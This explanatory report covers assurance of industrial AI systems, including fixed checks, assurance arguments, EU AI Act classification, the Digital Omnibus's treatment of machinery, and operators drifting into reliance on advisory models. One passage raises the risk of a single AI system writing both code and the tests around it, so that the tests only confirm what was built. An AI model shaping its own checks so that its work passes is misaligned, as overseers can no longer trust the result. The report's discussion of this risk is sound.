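Visual inspection is harder to guard because a simple rule can't recognise a scratch. A guard can check that the image is bright and sharp and that the camera is rejecting about as many panels as usual, but people still have to examine a sample of accepted panels. This approach suits process optimisation best and visual inspection least.

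Tan tried fixed checks in a 17-step analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI model wrote a program that generated the part's geometry. The result had to pass 23 automatic checks before it could enter the analysis, and it passed them all at the first attempt. Some of the calculated stresses later looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short of what Tan had specified in advance, so the procedure referred them to an engineer instead of passing them. This was a single run by the method's own inventor, and Tan does not claim that it saved time or made the part safe. Tan also warns that a check can work perfectly and still leave out part of what the engineers need. For example, if someone specifies the wrong thickness, a part made to that thickness will still pass the check.

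The same danger arises if one AI system produces both the work and the check. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted one AI system to write the code and another to write the safeguards around it. Otherwise, the engineer said, the tests cover what the developers built rather than what they should have built.

### Whether more assurance means fewer failures

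None of these trials followed a working industrial system and counted its failures. The emergency brake ran in a simulator, the first assessment of the art installation used old documents, and Meridian is fictional. Surve and colleagues say that their evaluation doesn't show that the method prevents incidents. The trials therefore provide no evidence that a plant using one of these methods would have fewer failures than one that only tested its model well.

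The trials show that assurance work can find faults before a system goes into use. The tests of SMIRK found too many false reports, and the assessment of RIOT found that nobody had checked it for bias. But a competent engineer might have found both problems without following a formal method.

A proper comparison would need many factories. If 10% of new inspection systems had a costly failure in their first year and a method halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 systems that used the method and 430 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies would volunteer their failures for such a study. A plant can more easily gather a little evidence itself, because it should be checking some accepted parts by hand anyway. If it records how many defects the camera misses, it can see whether a new step, such as having a second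 person check the labels, changes that number.

### Whether a flexible argument is easier to bend

People who want a system approved can choose claims that are easy to support and leave out the awkward ones. A fixed list at least requires them to address every topic. Participants in the machinery workshop raised the related problem that two auditors may judge the same assurance case differently. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but Adler and Kläs cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on these methods in decisions about critical systems.

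Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, respond by making the arguments stricter. They want each step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are true. Suppose the coffee machine plant argues that its camera found all the defects in a test and will therefore find nearly all of them in production. This isn't deductive. The plant would have to add that the test panels resemble normal production, that nobody used them for training, and that the lamps and lenses will stay as they were. Each added claim needs evidence and gives a reviewer something definite to challenge. This makes gaps in the argument easier to see, but the claims could still be false. Gathering the extra evidence also takes time, which makes a light method heavier.

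Developers and assessors can also satisfy a fixed list without serving its purpose. A developer can meet a requirement for a robustness test by choosing an easy test, and an assessor can complete a questionnaire about the wrong model. This can happen without dishonesty. SMIRK's developers followed a thorough method and published all their results, but the system still passed with a miss rate for men that was probably above the limit, because the limit applied only to the average miss rate.

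A sensible compromise for a plant is to make a few requirements non-negotiable and leave the rest flexible. The non-negotiable ones could be test images not used for training and a separate limit for each type of defect, both set before the test. A separate limit for each group of pedestrians would have exposed SMIRK's problem.

The buyer of the plastic panels has a good reason to look for weak points in the assurance argument, but drivers will never see the argument for a camera that inspected their brake discs. For parts like brake discs, the plant needs a reviewer who is independent of both the plant and its supplier.

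## Who decides that an industrial system is lower-risk

The brake disc camera needs an independent reviewer and the scratch camera doesn't, so somebody has to decide which kind of system a plant has. In aviation, the applicant proposes how critical a system is and the authority can disagree. In industry, people may be answering different questions, because "lower-risk" has at least three meanings.

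A lawyer who calls an industrial system lower-risk usually means that it is outside the high-risk category of the EU AI Act. That category is not divided into grades of risk.

By "lower-risk", a safety engineer may mean a low safety integrity level under IEC 61508. At level 1, the lowest of the four, a safety function may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed. Each level applies to a single safety function, so a system without one has no level. The level reflects how much the function must reduce the risk, so a press that could crush someone may have a level 1 function if a fence already provides most of the protection.

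A plant manager probably means that a failure wouldn't cost much.

The table applies the three meanings to four systems. The entries are judgements, since no authority has ruled on these invented cases.

| System | AI Act | IEC 61508 | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that looks for scratches on coffee machine panels | Not high-risk | No level | Little |
| Model that controls a €5 million batch of medicine ingredients, which a laboratory tests before release | Probably not high-risk | No level | A lot |
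| Camera that slows a small robot arm when someone comes near | Probably high-risk | Perhaps level 1, if the arm could only bruise someone | Little |
| Camera that looks for cracks in brake discs | Probably not high-risk | Probably no level | A lot, if there is a recall |

The Act fits the last two cases poorly. It would put the robot's camera in the same category as one that protects people from a lethal machine, although a safety engineer would place it near the bottom of the scale. The Act is probably too lenient on the camera that inspects brake discs. The Act covers components of regulated products, but this camera stays in the factory and is not a component of the disc. It is part of an inspection machine, and even if the danger of missing a crack made it a safety component of that machine, it would be high-risk only if the machine needed an outside assessment. A plant that relied on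 the Act alone could treat this camera as lightly as the one that looks for scratches, and a driver could die as a result.

### How the AI Act classifies industrial systems

The Act has two routes into the high-risk category. One is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it matters to energy plants. Most factory systems could enter only by the other route, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery, lifts and pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions:

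1. It is a safety component of such a product, or is itself such a product.
2. The law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply these conditions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

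A system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. A camera that stops a robot when someone enters its cell has a safety purpose. As an example of the second kind, the European Commission describes a model that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The model's purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A model that schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because a mistake would only mean a cold room or a higher bill.

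The draft guidelines exclude purely financial loss but count damage to property as harm, which would include a model overheating a kiln until its lining cracks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has made this a little clearer. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or quality control is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) makes an exception if a failure would endanger "health and safety", but doesn't mention property. A model that could ruin a kiln but not hurt anyone is therefore probably not a safety component, though the definition of the term still includes property.

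Under the Commission's draft, the second condition covers even some products that manufacturers can assess themselves. Some product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer follows official EU standards. The draft still counts these products as needing third-party assessment, because manufacturers that don't follow the standards can't assess their own products. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this captures more systems than businesses may have assumed, and gives 23 July as the deadline for comments on the draft.

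The provider decides whether a system meets these conditions. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, but a plant that builds a system for its own use is also a provider. Market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, supervise the decision.

Providers have a reason to prefer the lower category. The European Commission wants to stop the crudest way of claiming it, which is to exclude high-risk uses in the terms of service while promoting them in brochures. A provider that claims an exemption for a use listed in Annex III must also document its reasoning and register the system. The Act has no matching duty for a machine maker that decides its model is not a safety component. The maker might never record that decision, so an authority that questions it years later may have nothing to review.

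### Inspection, maintenance and process control

Visual inspection is usually outside the high-risk category because most of it concerns appearance, fit or missing parts. Article 6(1a) now confirms this for quality control that does not affect safety.

Predictive maintenance tools may or may not be safety components. The European Commission's draft treats detecting worn parts as a safety function if failing to replace them could injure someone. A model that monitors a conveyor bearing is probably outside the category, while one that predicts when a crane's rope needs replacing is probably a safety component. But the Commission's infrastructure examples include a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines that doesn't control safety functions and works alongside independent safety systems. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists this tool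 as not high-risk.

Two of the electricity grid examples are almost identical. In both, a model looks for unusual patterns in data from a running grid. McCann FitzGerald lists the first as high-risk because it monitors critical functions such as grid stability and shutdown procedures. The Commission says the second lacks a direct safety function because a human operator checks the anomalies and the model only informs the operator's decisions. The same software could fit either description, depending on how carefully the operator checks the anomalies.

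Whether a process-control model is lower-risk depends on the rest of the plant. A model that predicts a runaway rise in pressure and triggers a shutdown has a safety function, but one that sets a kiln's temperature to save gas does not. If a separate controller keeps the kiln within safe limits, the kiln model's failure shouldn't endanger anyone. If the operator later removes that controller, the model may become a safety component even though its code hasn't changed.

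### How the Act treats aviation

Annex I of the Act lists the product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment. Aviation is in Section B, to which most of the Act does not apply directly.

Article 108 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, changes aviation law by adding a paragraph to several articles of the Basic Regulation. When the Commission makes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. This is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. An aircraft maker will meet the requirements by following aviation rules, and aviation authorities will check that it does.

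"Take into account" is a fairly loose duty, so the Commission can decide that an existing aviation rule is already sufficient, or that a requirement doesn't suit aircraft. The Act also sets no deadline for the new aviation rules.

Article 108 originally applied this arrangement to airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus extends it to aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers by adding the same paragraph to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation. The Omnibus's recitals describe this as a technical correction, and airlines and airports did not have to change anything when it took effect on 27 July 2026. But the Commission will have to consider the AI Act when it next writes AI rules for those fields. EASA had planned to handle aerodromes with the domains outside the Act's scope, but they now fall within it.

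### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Negotiators had hoped to agree on the whole package in late April, but disagreement over the annex delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agree on the text |
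| 16 June 2026 | The Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force, three days after publication |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for products in Section A (originally 2 August 2027), and the new AI requirements for machinery have to apply by this date |

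The Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, through delegated acts. The Commission adopts these acts itself, but the Parliament or the Council can block them within two months. The requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy, and its provisions on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use those written for the AI Act to show that it complies.

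Machinery now has the same kind of arrangement as aviation, but stricter. The Commission has a deadline, must carry over more of the Act, and must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the Act.

The move doesn't make any machine lower-risk. Article 6(1), which contains the two conditions, still applies to Section B, so a camera that was a high-risk safety component of a robot in June is still one, but its maker's duties will come from a different law. Nothing changes for the scratch camera, which was never in the high-risk category.

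### Industry's case for the change

Machinery makers mainly argue that they would have had to do the same work twice. Under machinery law, the maker of a robot cell already has to identify dangers, reduce them and document the result. Under the AI Act, the maker would also have had to manage the risks of its AI, follow a second set of standards and perhaps find an assessment body with a second authorisation. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2606300299*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, insists that at least machinery had to move to Section B. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, sums up the result as "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety".

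The argument has some force, because machine makers and their inspectors know the safety law for their machines. However, the AI Act already let companies build the assessment of AI risks into their existing risk and quality systems, as the trade unions stressed in *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, a statement on the website of EAKL, Estonia's trade union confederation. A well-organised maker could have kept a single set of documents. But the Commission's guidance on combining AI risk assessment with existing systems isn't due until August 2027, so in 2026 nobody could be sure how well this would work. The recitals of the Omnibus don't estimate how much duplication the move avoids.

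The gain is clearest for companies that only make machines. Pressure equipment stays in Section A, so a company that sells both packaging robots and pressure vessels with AI safety functions will have to follow both arrangements. For Section A products, the Omnibus lets the Commission waive individual AI Act requirements where another law protects people equally well. The lobby paper had suggested changes to a similar mechanism in case machinery stayed in Section A.

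Machine makers still have duties during those two years. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises them to assess risks against current technical standards until official ones exist, and to take account of the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

### The trade unions' case against it

Ståhl and Romani (2026), who work for the European Trade Union Confederation, make their case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* with a story about a forklift. An experienced driver gets a new forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise the colleague as a person, and the driver brakes manually just in time. Afterwards, nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault, because the system kept no record.

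Ståhl and Romani argue that the Omnibus leaves workers without AI-specific protection until August 2028 and that nobody knows how much of the AI Act will survive the transfer. They add that standards can't fill the gap, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

They overstate the immediate loss when they write that the Act's obligations "no longer apply" to AI safety components in machinery, because those obligations had not started to apply. The original date was August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed it by a year for lifts and pressure equipment as well. If the Commission acts on time, forklift makers and lift makers will have to start complying on the same day.

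A lift maker's duties start in August 2028 whatever happens, but a forklift maker's new duties depend on rules that the Commission still has to write and may not finish on time. EU institutions have a poor record on timing, as the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties partly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Ståhl and Romani's demand for a clear timetable with milestones is reasonable.

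They also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is mostly right, but the regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, does cover some uses of AI. Its list of higher-risk machines, as quoted by the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions, includes those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". An independent body has to assess these machines. Their makers also have to enable them to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only to show the authorities that the machine complies, so this rule would not give a safety representative at the warehouse the right to see it.

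According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives say the entry's meaning has not been settled, so it isn't clear which machines it covers. A frozen model, the kind most factories use, arguably stopped evolving when its training ended. If the entry leaves out frozen models, the forklift might not need third-party assessment, and its braking system might then not be high-risk under the AI Act. That exclusion could matter more to the driver than the move from Section A to Section B.

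The unions also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like AI-supported braking. industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial trade unions, warned the Parliament's lead negotiator that any further narrowing could amount to deregulation. The final text gives them less reason to worry than they expected. A brake meant to prevent collisions has a safety purpose under both the old and new definitions. Article 6(1b) would still cover a brake sold as a convenience if its failure endangered people, for example by stopping a forklift so suddenly that the load fell on someone.

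A brake that fails to act is a harder case. If the driver watches the road as carefully as before, no one is worse off than with a forklift that lacks the system, but if the driver has come to rely on it, the same failure could kill the colleague. The danger therefore depends partly on the driver's habits, which the maker can't see when it classifies the system.

industriAll Europe also wanted a binding clause to guarantee that the transfer would not reduce protection, and asked whether the Commission had assessed the effects on worker safety. The requirement for "consistent" protection comes close to such a clause, but the Commission will be the first to judge whether its own rules satisfy it.

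### From advice to reliance

Pilots worry about depending too much on cockpit aids, and factory operators can become just as dependent without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a kiln operator at first checks each temperature a model suggests against the readings, but after a few months only glances at the suggestions. The plant then gives the operator a second kiln. When the operator retires, the replacement has never set a temperature without the model. Each step is sensible by itself, but the model is now running the kiln, while the plant's only assessment describes it as a tool that gives advice.

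The Act deals with deliberate changes better than with gradual ones. Under Article 25, a plant that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the coffee machine plant started using its camera to rank workers by how many panels they scratch, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The original supplier would have to pass on documents and known weaknesses unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, as many suppliers will presumably do in their manuals.

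An operator who stops checking the model's advice doesn't obviously change the intended purpose, because the manual still describes the model as an adviser. If the model is part of a machine, Article 25 no longer seems to apply, because it isn't among the articles that still cover Section B or those that the Commission has to carry over. The Machinery Regulation gives the maker's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a machine, but that rule concerns physical or digital changes, and the operator hasn't changed the machine or its software.

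The plant itself therefore has to look for the drift. It could agree in advance that any of the following would lead to a new assessment.

| Trigger | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The plant removes or reduces another check, such as a manual inspection or a separate controller | The original classification may have depended on that check |
| Someone connects the model's output directly to the equipment | Advice has become control |
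| The system moves to a new product or line | A missed defect may now hurt someone |
| Operators change far fewer suggestions than they used to | The model may have improved, or they may have stopped looking |
| Operators accept suggestions faster than they could check them | The check exists only on paper |
| The plant can't run properly with the model switched off | People now depend on it |
| A year has passed | Some changes are too gradual to set off any other trigger |

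The first three are events that a plant can add to the form it already uses to approve changes. The next two need data, which most systems can log. If operators changed 60 of the first 1,000 suggestions and only 2 of the latest 1,000, the plant can't tell from those numbers alone whether the model got better. It can test whether operators still catch errors by inserting some wrong suggestions, with the controller set to block any that the operators accept. If they catch all 20 of 20, the plant can say with 95% confidence that they catch more than 86% of such errors. If they catch only 5, the plant should regard the model as making the decisions.

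Switching the model off for a shift is probably the most revealing test. The Commission exempts some maintenance tools for infrastructure partly because the infrastructure can function without them, and this test shows directly whether a plant can function without its model. The plant will lose some output, and it shouldn't try the test where a mistake could hurt someone unless it has a proven fallback.

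When a trigger occurs, the plant can restore the missing check or accept that the model now makes the decision and assess it on that basis. The production manager has a reason to postpone either, because restoring the check slows the line and reassessing the model costs money. Someone else, such as the head of quality or safety, should therefore have the authority to insist on the reassessment.
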